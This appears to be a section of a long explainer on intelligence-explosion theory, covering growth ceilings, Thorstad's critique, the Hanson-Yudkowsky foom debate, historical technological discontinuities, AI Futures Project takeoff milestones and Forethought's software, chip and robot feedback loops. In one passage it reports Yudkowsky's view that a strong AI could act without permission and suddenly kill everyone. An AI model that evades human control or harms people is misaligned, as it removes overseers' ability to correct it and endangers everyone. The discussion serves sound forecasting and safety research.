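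### One acceleration and one plateau

A floor on generation time is not the only limit. At some level *A* itself may stop rising, and Ord thinks that a plausible explosion would run into both limits in turn. He divides it into phases, numbered from zero:

0. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
1. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and growth speeds up.
2. Generation times approach their minimum, and AI improves at a new, much faster exponential rate.
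3. AI approaches a ceiling, and its growth slows to a halt.

Only phase 1 is faster than exponential. The sequence also assumes that each loop multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each loop added a constant amount instead, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

Ord lists several kinds of ceiling that could end the process:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict everything in a chaotic system.
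- *Resources.* The best possible AI running on the energy of one star might be less intelligent than one with a galaxy at its disposal.
- *Hardware.* The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *Algorithms.* The best neural network may fall far short of the best way to use the same computing power.
- *Training data.* Some knowledge isn't in the data, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
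- *The starting point.* The first AI to enter the loop may have limitations that stall it long before any of the others apply.

An explosion could stop at any level on this list, though people often picture superintelligence at the top, close to omniscient. Two explosions could stop at quite different levels.

By the growth-rate test, the whole sequence contains one singularity, the switch to much faster growth in phase 1. Growth slows in phase 3 and nothing in the model would speed it up again, so a second surge has to come from something that raises the ceiling.

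Some of the ceilings are easier to raise than others. Nothing can raise a limit on intelligence itself. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could only reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential. That ceiling would rise too gradually for an explosion. But a new kind of chip, algorithm or source of experience could fairly suddenly remove the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and training data.

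### From a plateau to a second surge

Kurzweil has described technological progress this way. In Sandberg's account of Kurzweil's theory, a paradigm, meaning a basic approach to a problem, gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a new paradigm takes over. Shrinking transistors is one paradigm, and vacuum tubes were an earlier one.

Kurzweil's new paradigms are a reason to expect more growth after a plateau, but not necessarily a second singularity, because they allow exponential growth to continue. Computing moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and its cost fell along a fairly regular curve throughout. To cause a second singularity, a new paradigm would have to make growth much faster than the earlier trend.

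The timing depends on a race between two things. The first surge leaves behind a greater capacity for research, which helps with finding the next paradigm. But the next paradigm may also be much harder to find. As a simple illustration with invented numbers, suppose that

waiting time = difficulty of the next paradigm ÷ research capacity

and that the first wait is ten years. Each surge then multiplies research capacity by 10. In the easy case, each new paradigm is 3 times as hard to find as the one before. In the hard case, it is 30 times as hard.

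| Plateau after | Research capacity | Difficulty, easy case | Wait, easy case | Difficulty, hard case | Wait, hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First surge | 1 | 10 | 10 years | 10 | 10 years |
| Second surge | 10 | 30 | 3 years | 300 | 30 years |
| Third surge | 100 | 90 | 0.9 years | 9,000 | 90 years |

In the easy case surges come more often over time, and in the hard case they become rarer. The waits between surges get shorter only if capacity grows by a larger factor than difficulty. The same condition applies to doublings in the growth equation.

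The same limits apply here. In the easy case, the waits shrink so fast that infinitely many surges would fit into a little over 14 years. That can't happen, because finding a paradigm takes experiments, and using it may take new factories. If no wait could be shorter than a year, the surges would come after waits of 10 years, 3 years, and then one year each time. They would then stop coming faster, and a tenfold increase every year would soon be the trend people expected.

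Even the hard case contains one follow-on singularity, if each surge breaks the trend. The second surge comes ten years after the first, a far shorter gap than the centuries since the Industrial Revolution. The first surge would also be a cause of the second. If it multiplied research capacity by ten, finding the same paradigm without it would have taken a hundred years. The chain ends only after the second surge, when the waits lengthen to 30 years and then 90.

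The illustration ignores how long the surges themselves last. It also assumes that a next paradigm always exists, and that capacity and difficulty each grow by a fixed factor every time. Nobody knows either factor, but there are historical figures for how quickly research has become harder in particular fields, and sceptics have used them well.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that its intelligence would then grow exponentially or faster until it was several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argues that its defenders haven't supplied that evidence.

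Thorstad has a point about how much Bostrom and Chalmers assume. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Chalmers assumes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, but designed a computer when the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

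Thorstad's best-documented objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies added enough labour and money to make up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from running out of easy discoveries, not from the researchers' failings.

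This is a serious problem for human research, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a feedback loop. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law went through about 21 doublings in that period, so each took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the supply of research labour. With twice the labour, 14 percent more work would take about 57 percent as long, so progress would accelerate. This calculation favours an explosion, since it assumes that research needs only AI labour and that doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. Still, the fall in productivity alone doesn't rule out an explosion. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include it, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*,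 find that feedback between different areas of research can offset it.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. AI research needs chips, power stations and mines as well as ideas, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good reason to expect a minimum generation time, but it doesn't establish how short that minimum is. Even research that was only ten times as fast would be remarkable.

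Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts suggest that silicon chips can improve only so far, which makes it more likely that a first explosion would end in a plateau. They are much weaker evidence about what a different kind of hardware could do.

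Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

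This argument depends heavily on how people measure performance, since linear gains in a chess or Go rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name measures that do grow exponentially. METR's time horizon has since become an obvious candidate, though Ord doubts that it measures intelligence as a whole. A vertical asymptote, however, would remain even on a logarithmic scale.

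### A weaker explosion

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and a co-author answered critics such as Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one that makes less extreme claims about growth. They think the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for explosive growth. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a position closer to the middle. It calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable" but describes as credible the idea that self-improvement could bring rapid changes large enough to matter for safety.

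Much of the disagreement about the strong version is over how useful copies of a researcher would be. Davidson and his co-author assume by default that doubling effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it) doubles the number of AI researchers. A critic can object that a thousand copies of one excellent engineer would share the same blind spots, and that science often advances through disagreement. But a company that hires a thousand humans soon runs out of excellent ones, and copies could learn different things once they started work.

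Solomonoff was more optimistic than either side. In an afterthought to his essay, he suggested that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would be much more than *n* times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can in conversation. If he was right, *s* in the growth equation would be greater than 1, and an explosion would be much easier to start.

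Anyone who falls back on the weak version has less reason to expect a chain. A smaller explosion may still be dangerous enough to worry about, but it leaves less research capacity for finding the next paradigm. In the waiting-time illustration, suppose each surge multiplies capacity by 2 instead of 10, while each new paradigm is still 3 times as hard to find as the last. The waits then grow from 10 years to 15 and then 22.5.

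## Whether takeoff comes in jumps

A growth equation describes a smooth curve, but inventions arrive one at a time, and a few lead to far more progress than the rest. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks about what this means for AI, on a blog they shared at the time. Yudkowsky expected a single project to leap far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks, while Hanson expected growth to speed up across many companies at once. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which "foom" means the sudden leap.

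Yudkowsky's side of the argument has roughly five premises:

1. One discovery often opens the way to others, so progress can leap even when nobody works harder.
2. The step from ape brains to human brains shows that modest changes to the design of a mind can have enormous effects.
3. Neither evolution nor human engineers could redesign the process that was doing the designing, but an AI could.
4. Once each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement, progress runs away.
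5. The project where this happens can keep most of the gains to itself.

### Cascades, cycles, insights and recursion

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky described several ways steady effort can produce sudden progress. One is a *cascade*, in which one advance opens the way to another of a different kind. His main example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ enormously. Yudkowsky guessed that modelling other minds led to better self-modelling, which made language possible. Language then brought politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit a rival. He admitted that fossils can't establish the true order, but natural selection need not have sped up at any point to produce the sudden gain in ability.

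Farming is another of his examples. Settled farmers traded repeatedly with the same people, which led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farm surpluses also fed specialists, who could spend their whole lives thinking about one subject.

In a cascade, the first advance causes later ones, which makes it the closest thing in the debate to a chain of singularities. But a step counts as a singularity only if it breaks the trend, and Hanson denies that writing did, because the farming-era economy kept growing at the same rate. So farming may have led to writing, but only farming would count as a singularity. The steps in human evolution are also hard to count as a chain, because they came so close together on the scale of the fossil record that they look like a single jump.

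A *cycle* feeds its output back in as input. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With 57 layers in place and the control rod far enough out, *k* was 1.0006, so every 100,000 fissions led to 100,060 in the next round. The reaction doubled about every 1,155 rounds, or two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, which multiplied its intensity about 16,000 times.

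If *k* had been 0.9994, the reaction would have levelled off. Anyone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong, and Yudkowsky thought that people could make the same mistake about AI. He conceded that software would not follow such a regular curve, because nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. The reaction also grew at a constant exponential rate once *k* passed 1, so there was only one break in its growth.

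An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Insights can lead to other insights, but they don't form cycles. Nobody can make calculus twice as powerful by repeating what Newton did. A chain driven by insights would need a new one at each step, and the theory doesn't predict when the next will come.

*Recursion, Magic* is about recursion, which happens when the product of a design process improves the designer. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If programmers run the compiler on itself, it becomes faster but still produces the same output, so running it on itself again gains nothing. He expected an AI that could do AI theory to escape this limit, because it could change what it was able to think of as well as how fast it thought.

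### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that tools improve other tools. He opened the debate by imagining a company, UberTool, that finds a set of tools that improve one another, keeps its best improvements secret and uses them to build still better tools. He asked whether a sensible investor would expect UberTool to overtake the world economy. He argued that groups of tools do sometimes enter what he called a storm of mutual improvement, but that most storms soon run out. By his count, at most three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate.

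In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a real UberTool of sorts, a team that built tools to make itself better at building tools. The tools were excellent, but the team never gained a large lead over the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that this loop was too weak because better software left the engineers' brains unchanged. One reader of *Recursion, Magic* doubted that modern computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than in the 1950s, especially at making better computer tools.

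Hanson thought that growth comes mostly from many small innovations, and that most of them spread as competitors copy them, buy them or hire the people who made them. A project that is ahead in one area therefore still depends on everyone else's progress in the others. He applied the same idea to human evolution. If humans pulled ahead of other apes because they could pass innovations on to one another, the gap between the species is evidence for the power of sharing, and much weaker evidence of what a redesigned brain could do alone.

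Hanson also distrusted concepts that nobody had tested against data. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that the story of Fermi's pile undercut Yudkowsky's case, because Fermi had a tested theory and calculated in advance which layer would make the pile critical, while Yudkowsky had no such calculation for AI. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a handful of historical events. Both complaints seem fair, since neither man had a model in 2008 that could predict how much improvement would be enough for a runaway.

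Hanson's point about storms bears more on whether one singularity would set off others than his point about sharing does. Either a leap inside one company or a faster world economy could count as a first singularity. But if feedback loops start often and rarely change the growth rate, a first singularity could start many more loops without causing a second.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

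In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute one that evidence could settle. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a system gains when it uses its thinking to get better hardware or mental software.

The exponent *r* in the growth equation reduces the answer to one number, but the returns could be high at one level of capability and low at another.

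Yudkowsky again drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. If each step towards greater intelligence had been far harder than the last, evolution should have slowed down, and he saw no sign that it had. This is a reasonable argument about the range between apes and humans, but there is nothing comparable to examine above that range. The gains also came from evolution, not from brains improving their own design.

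During the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would probably either peter out or explode, because a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. A minimum time for each loop of self-improvement weakens this argument, because it can produce steady exponential growth without such precisely diminishing returns.

Uneven returns would favor a chain most, since they could produce a plateau and then a second surge. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the returns curve it believed in and say which historical facts would rule that curve out. But no one has measured returns well enough to tell whether the curve has a second steep section.

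### Why weaker versions should come first

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's paper as an example of the case for fast takeoff and Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* as an example of the case for slow takeoff. Christiano expects a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

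He expects this because people rarely build the strong version of a technology first. Before there is AI powerful enough to make the economy grow by 100 percent a year, there should be weaker AI that makes it grow by, say, 50 percent, and he thinks the gap between them is likely to be years. Companies would have strong reason to use the weaker version as soon as it was profitable. The stronger version would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed and face powerful rivals.

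Christiano also answers the argument from apes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so we should expect them to be bad at both, and a small change in what evolution favoured could produce a large change in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so they are unlikely to miss an easy, enormous improvement for long.

AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to estimates of past world output, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this test the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, even though it changed the growth rate as much as anything in recorded history, so a slow takeoff can still be a singularity.

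His test cannot identify a chain, however, because ever shorter doublings can all lie on a single smooth curve.

Yudkowsky disagrees that output is the right thing to watch. In a later exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Regulation or slow adoption might keep weaker AIs out of most of the economy, while a stronger one could act without anyone's permission. If he is right, economic statistics would give no warning of the first jump, and no one would be alive to observe a second.

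### Jumps in the history of technology

If technologies usually arrive in weak versions first, large jumps should be rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the most thorough test of this. Its researchers collected 21 cases of progress that they or others suspected of being sudden, such as nuclear weapons and the cotton gin, and found data on 38 related trends.

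They measured each jump in years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump moderate if it was worth at least 10 years and large if it was worth at least 100. They called it "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from a clear trend.

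They found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. The jumps came from 63 events, since one event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, which is an upper estimate for technology in general because the researchers looked for sudden cases. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and found 12 with big jumps. Assuming a third of those would survive closer study, the rate is 4 in 50, which the author suspected was still too high.

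The size of a jump depends on what curve people expect. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships also fits a hyperbola that goes to infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following that curve, and by most measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

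Before some jumps, the weaker versions that Christiano would expect do exist, but they don't appear in the record being measured. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of flight. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about the speed of a fast ocean liner. Planes improved over the next sixteen years, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop, so the improvements didn't affect the speed record for crossing it. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record rose fourfold at once. Investors in ocean liners would have seen a jump where investors in aviation saw steady progress.

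Jumps often came with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Before the Fairey Delta 2 flew in 1956, records for flying speed rose by 16 miles per hour each year, and afterwards they rose by 129. Grace cautions that the link between jumps and changes of pace was a quick observation, but if it holds, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. Progress could speed up just once, though, without a second jump.

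The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend, and neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in neural networks.

### Whether one jump set off another

In a chain, one jump causes the next. The researchers did not systematically test for this, but their ten large, robust events are few enough to check one by one.

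| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years | Did an earlier jump cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | About 8,500 | None known |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | No |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | No |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Perhaps, the first cable |
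| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | No |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 | No, but the First World War helped produce both this and the Paris Gun |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | 132 | No |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | No |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | In part, nuclear weapons |
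| 1987 | YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Yes, a smaller jump in 1986 |

The *Great Eastern* laid the 1866 cable, so Grace asked whether the jump in ship size had caused the jump in cables. She thought this implausible. Other ships had laid the 1858 cable, and such a large ship was probably not essential for the 1866 one. The 1858 cable is a better candidate, since it carried messages for about a month and proved that the idea worked. But it then failed, and Grace attributes most of the eight-year wait for another to lack of support. The early failures may have delayed the 1866 cable enough to offset the help from that brief success.

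Nuclear weapons made intercontinental missiles worth building. The first such missile, the Soviet R-7, was enormously expensive and not very accurate, and its designers built it to carry a nuclear warhead. But rockets were already improving faster than aircraft, so a missile would probably have broken the record eventually even without the bomb.

The clearest causal link is in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* shows the record rising slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to less than 30 by the early 1980s. Theory appeared to rule out anything much higher. Then in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate. The discovery led others to look at similar materials, and within about a year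 they had found YBCO, which worked at 93 kelvin, and another that worked at 105.

This is a small example of a chain. The previous jump was in 1941, so the gap between jumps fell from 45 years to one, and the 1986 discovery explains the timing of the next. The chain also began by breaking a supposed ceiling. But progress soon settled into a steady rise of 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. At that new rate, the step from 93 to 105 kelvin equalled only about two years of progress. The episode also concerned one property of one class of materials, so it would fail the requirement that a singularity show up in several measures.

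The pyramids followed a similar course. In about a century, Egyptians built the five tallest structures up to that time, with heights rising from 62.5 to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The intervals between the ten events do not shrink. From the second telegraph onwards, they were 52, 1, 12, 14, 12 and 30 years. Of the 12 trends with a large, robust jump, only two had another. Message speed jumped with each of two cables, and the delivery of weapons across the Atlantic jumped with the flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957. So past technology offers little support for the idea that big jumps tend to set off others.

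It is less clear how far this applies to AI, because AI, unlike a pyramid or a bridge, could do research. Superconductors are the best example partly because other researchers learned from the first discovery where to look, and an AI capable of research could provide such leads in every field at once.

### The milestones of AI 2027 and its successors

Some forecasts divide takeoff into stages. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. The scenario was based on the group's *Takeoff Forecast*, which has four milestones: a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence.

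For each gap, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work, with the speed-up growing along the way. As with the waits between paradigms, later gaps take less calendar time only if the speed-up grows faster than the difficulty.

In *AI 2027*, with the forecasters' median figures, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. This result was close to an assumption, because the forecasters had crudely worked out how fast research was getting harder from their own guess about the first gap.

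Their newer AI Futures Model has five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of an AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all of the project's AI software research, choosing experiments as well as the best human |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
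| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually every cognitive task |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task |

The new model calculates the shrinkage from separate estimates, including how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments ("research taste") and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With median values, and better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about 26 months. At the *AI 2027* ratio of 0.7, they would take a little over three months.

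The results are very uncertain. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of the model's simulations, and in 17 percent they shrink at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growing computing power and better automated coding, which make takeoff faster. The model now calculates whether doublings get shorter instead of assuming the answer, but its inputs are partly guesswork.

In December 2025, the model, run with forecaster Eli Lifland's estimates, gave a 26 percent chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would take less than three years. Lifland adjusted these figures to 30 and 60 percent to account for things the model omits. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project updated the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software. This made the predicted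 takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect when each generation takes a minimum amount of time.

Forecast dates for the first milestone have moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Both were more than a year earlier than three months before, and the mid-2026 update moved them slightly earlier again. The main complaint in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is that one setting, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, could shift the date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on AI's effect on programmers' productivity and the other on AI companies' revenue,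 and all three give similar answers.

Even in its fastest runs, the model describes only one explosion. The same formulas apply at every stage, and the milestones mark levels on a continuous curve, as 10, 100 and 1,000 do on an exponential. After superintelligence, progress slows as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Some runs fizzle before that point, and AI then needs more computing power to go further. The model leaves out the possibility that AI would automate chip design and manufacture, which is the main reason Lifland puts the probability of a takeoff in less than three years above the model's estimate.

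## From software to chips to industry

AI progress depends on hardware as well as software. Better chips and more chips both make AI more capable, and AI might eventually design and make them. Tom Davidson and two co-authors at Forethought build on this possibility in the most concrete account of how one explosion could set off another. They describe three feedback loops, which would probably start one after another and then run at the same time.

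### The three loops

In the *software loop*, AI takes over from the research staff of AI companies and improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques that turn computing power into useful work. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months, though some improvements made after training take only days.

In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research and design work of the companies that design AI chips (such as Nvidia), manufacture them (such as TSMC), and build the machines that print them (such as ASML). The number of factories stays the same, but each chip does more. Factories need many months to adopt a new technology and print a useful stock of chips.

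In the *chip production loop*, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them, so the number of chips rises. A new factory takes years to build.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
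| Chip production | Years | 80% | 5 on Earth, 9 more in space |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The authors call all these numbers very rough. The chances do not account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because the next doubling can then draw on more than twice the resources. In the past, each doubling of research on computer hardware produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The authors expect a lower return from AI, which would supply only the thinking, but probably still more than one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots raises the return further.

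The software figure in the last column starts from the human brain, which needs roughly 10²⁴ calculations to learn what an adult knows. The estimate assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. A further guess is that software could eventually become ten million times as efficient as the brain, for a total of 12 orders of magnitude. For chips, the estimate is two orders of magnitude from the present kind of technology and four more from approaching Landauer's limit, a physical bound on how little energy ordinary computing can use. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and a billion-fold beyond that if solar panels in space captured the sun's entire output.

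If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, the software loop could produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Chip technology could add two more, and chip production another two to five.

The authors expect AI to take over the software research loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research happens at other companies, where experts pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

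### One explosion or several

The three feedback loops may not produce three separate explosions. A *software explosion* needs only the first loop. If that loop is too weak, an *AI-technology explosion* could still start once AI also improves chips. If that fails too, a *full-stack explosion* could start once robots build the factories. "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" puts the chance of acceleration at 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent with the first two loops and 90 percent with all three.

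Together, these figures imply a 50 percent chance that software is enough for acceleration, a 25 percent chance that acceleration has to wait for chip technology and a 15 percent chance that it has to wait for robots. In the last case, the first explosion already uses every loop on the list, so none is left to power a second.

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

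- *Gradual.* Only the full set of loops is strong enough. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.
- *Bumpy.* A software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. Later explosions, through chips or through chips and factories, start somewhat slowly and become extremely fast.
- *Rapid.* A software explosion of a millionfold or more improves technology so much that the delays in the other loops shrink. The later explosions start quickly, before anyone notices the first one slowing.

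By the growth-rate test, the gradual scenario contains one singularity and the bumpy one contains two or three. Separate singularities are hardest to identify in the rapid scenario, where the gaps between loops are shortest. If growth never slows between the loops, it may look like one long acceleration.

The number of loops also depends partly on how the authors chose to divide them. They note that they could have separated chip design from basic research on materials, or improvements made during training from those made afterwards. Listing more loops would not mean more singularities.

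### From technology to industry

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how the process could continue beyond chips. A huge supply of artificial researchers could work on every science, which might produce a *technology explosion*, with a century of progress in a decade. The new technology would include better robots, which could start an *industrial explosion*, a rapid and lasting increase in the rate of industrial growth.

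Industry can build more factories today but not more workers, a limit that would disappear if robots did all the work. If every set of robots and factories did nothing but make one complete copy of itself each year, a single set would become 1,024 sets after ten years. In a review of economic research on AI, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to reproduce themselves would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions.

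For a software explosion to set off an industrial one, four things have to be true:

1. The software explosion supplies a great deal of research labour.
2. That labour speeds up hardware and robotics.
3. Physical work doesn't hold the process back.
4. The later loops keep going under their own power.

### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI able to do all of an AI company's research might create dramatically better AI within months, without any new chips. Whether it does depends on the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research doubles. In the growth equation, these returns are *s* ÷ *d*. They are above 1 exactly when the exponent *r* is above 1, which is when growth accelerates.

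Published estimates fall on both sides of that line, with central figures from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. In the newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. That gives returns of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep the loop going.

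Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over new kinds of research task as well as become cheaper to run. In older models, enough weak researchers equal one strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need people hold up research, while a fixed number of artificial researchers must cover more and more tasks if AI only learns new ones.

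Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the second kind of progress, AI learning new tasks, from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that AI can complete. If long tasks are as common in research as in METR's test set, AI takes on about 60 percent of the work still left to people each time the horizon doubles. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, although Tadepalli attributes less than half of that growth to better software. These figures give returns of 3.45, so AI is learning new tasks more than fast enough, and efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

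Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The result depends mostly on how fast software efficiency is improving. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but it happened in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate of improvement differ tenfold.

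In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since early 2025 has been 9 percent a point, but this relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably exaggerated. They also think the gain per point is rising. This is consistent with Tadepalli's result, since a loop can be too weak today and become strong enough once AI does more of the work.

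Two other possibilities in the same paper matter more for a chain. One is a "growth spurt". Suppose that running an AI model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the model would be only twice as efficient, and progress would then stall. A software explosion could end this way after a short surge. If AI later learned to improve the second process, another surge could follow without better chips.

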